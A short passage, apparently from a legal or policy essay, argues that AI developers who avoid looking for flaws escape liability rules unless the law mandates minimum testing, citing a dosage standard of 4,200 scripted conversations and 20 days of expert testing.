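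Neither answer deals with a company that avoids looking for flaws, since it has nothing to report or conceal. The law therefore has to require a minimum amount of testing, such as the 4,200 scripted conversations and 20 days of expert testing in the dosage standard. The promise of leniency should then apply only to developers that have done at least that much. Courts could likewise treat a developer as knowing about any flaw that the required tests would have revealed.
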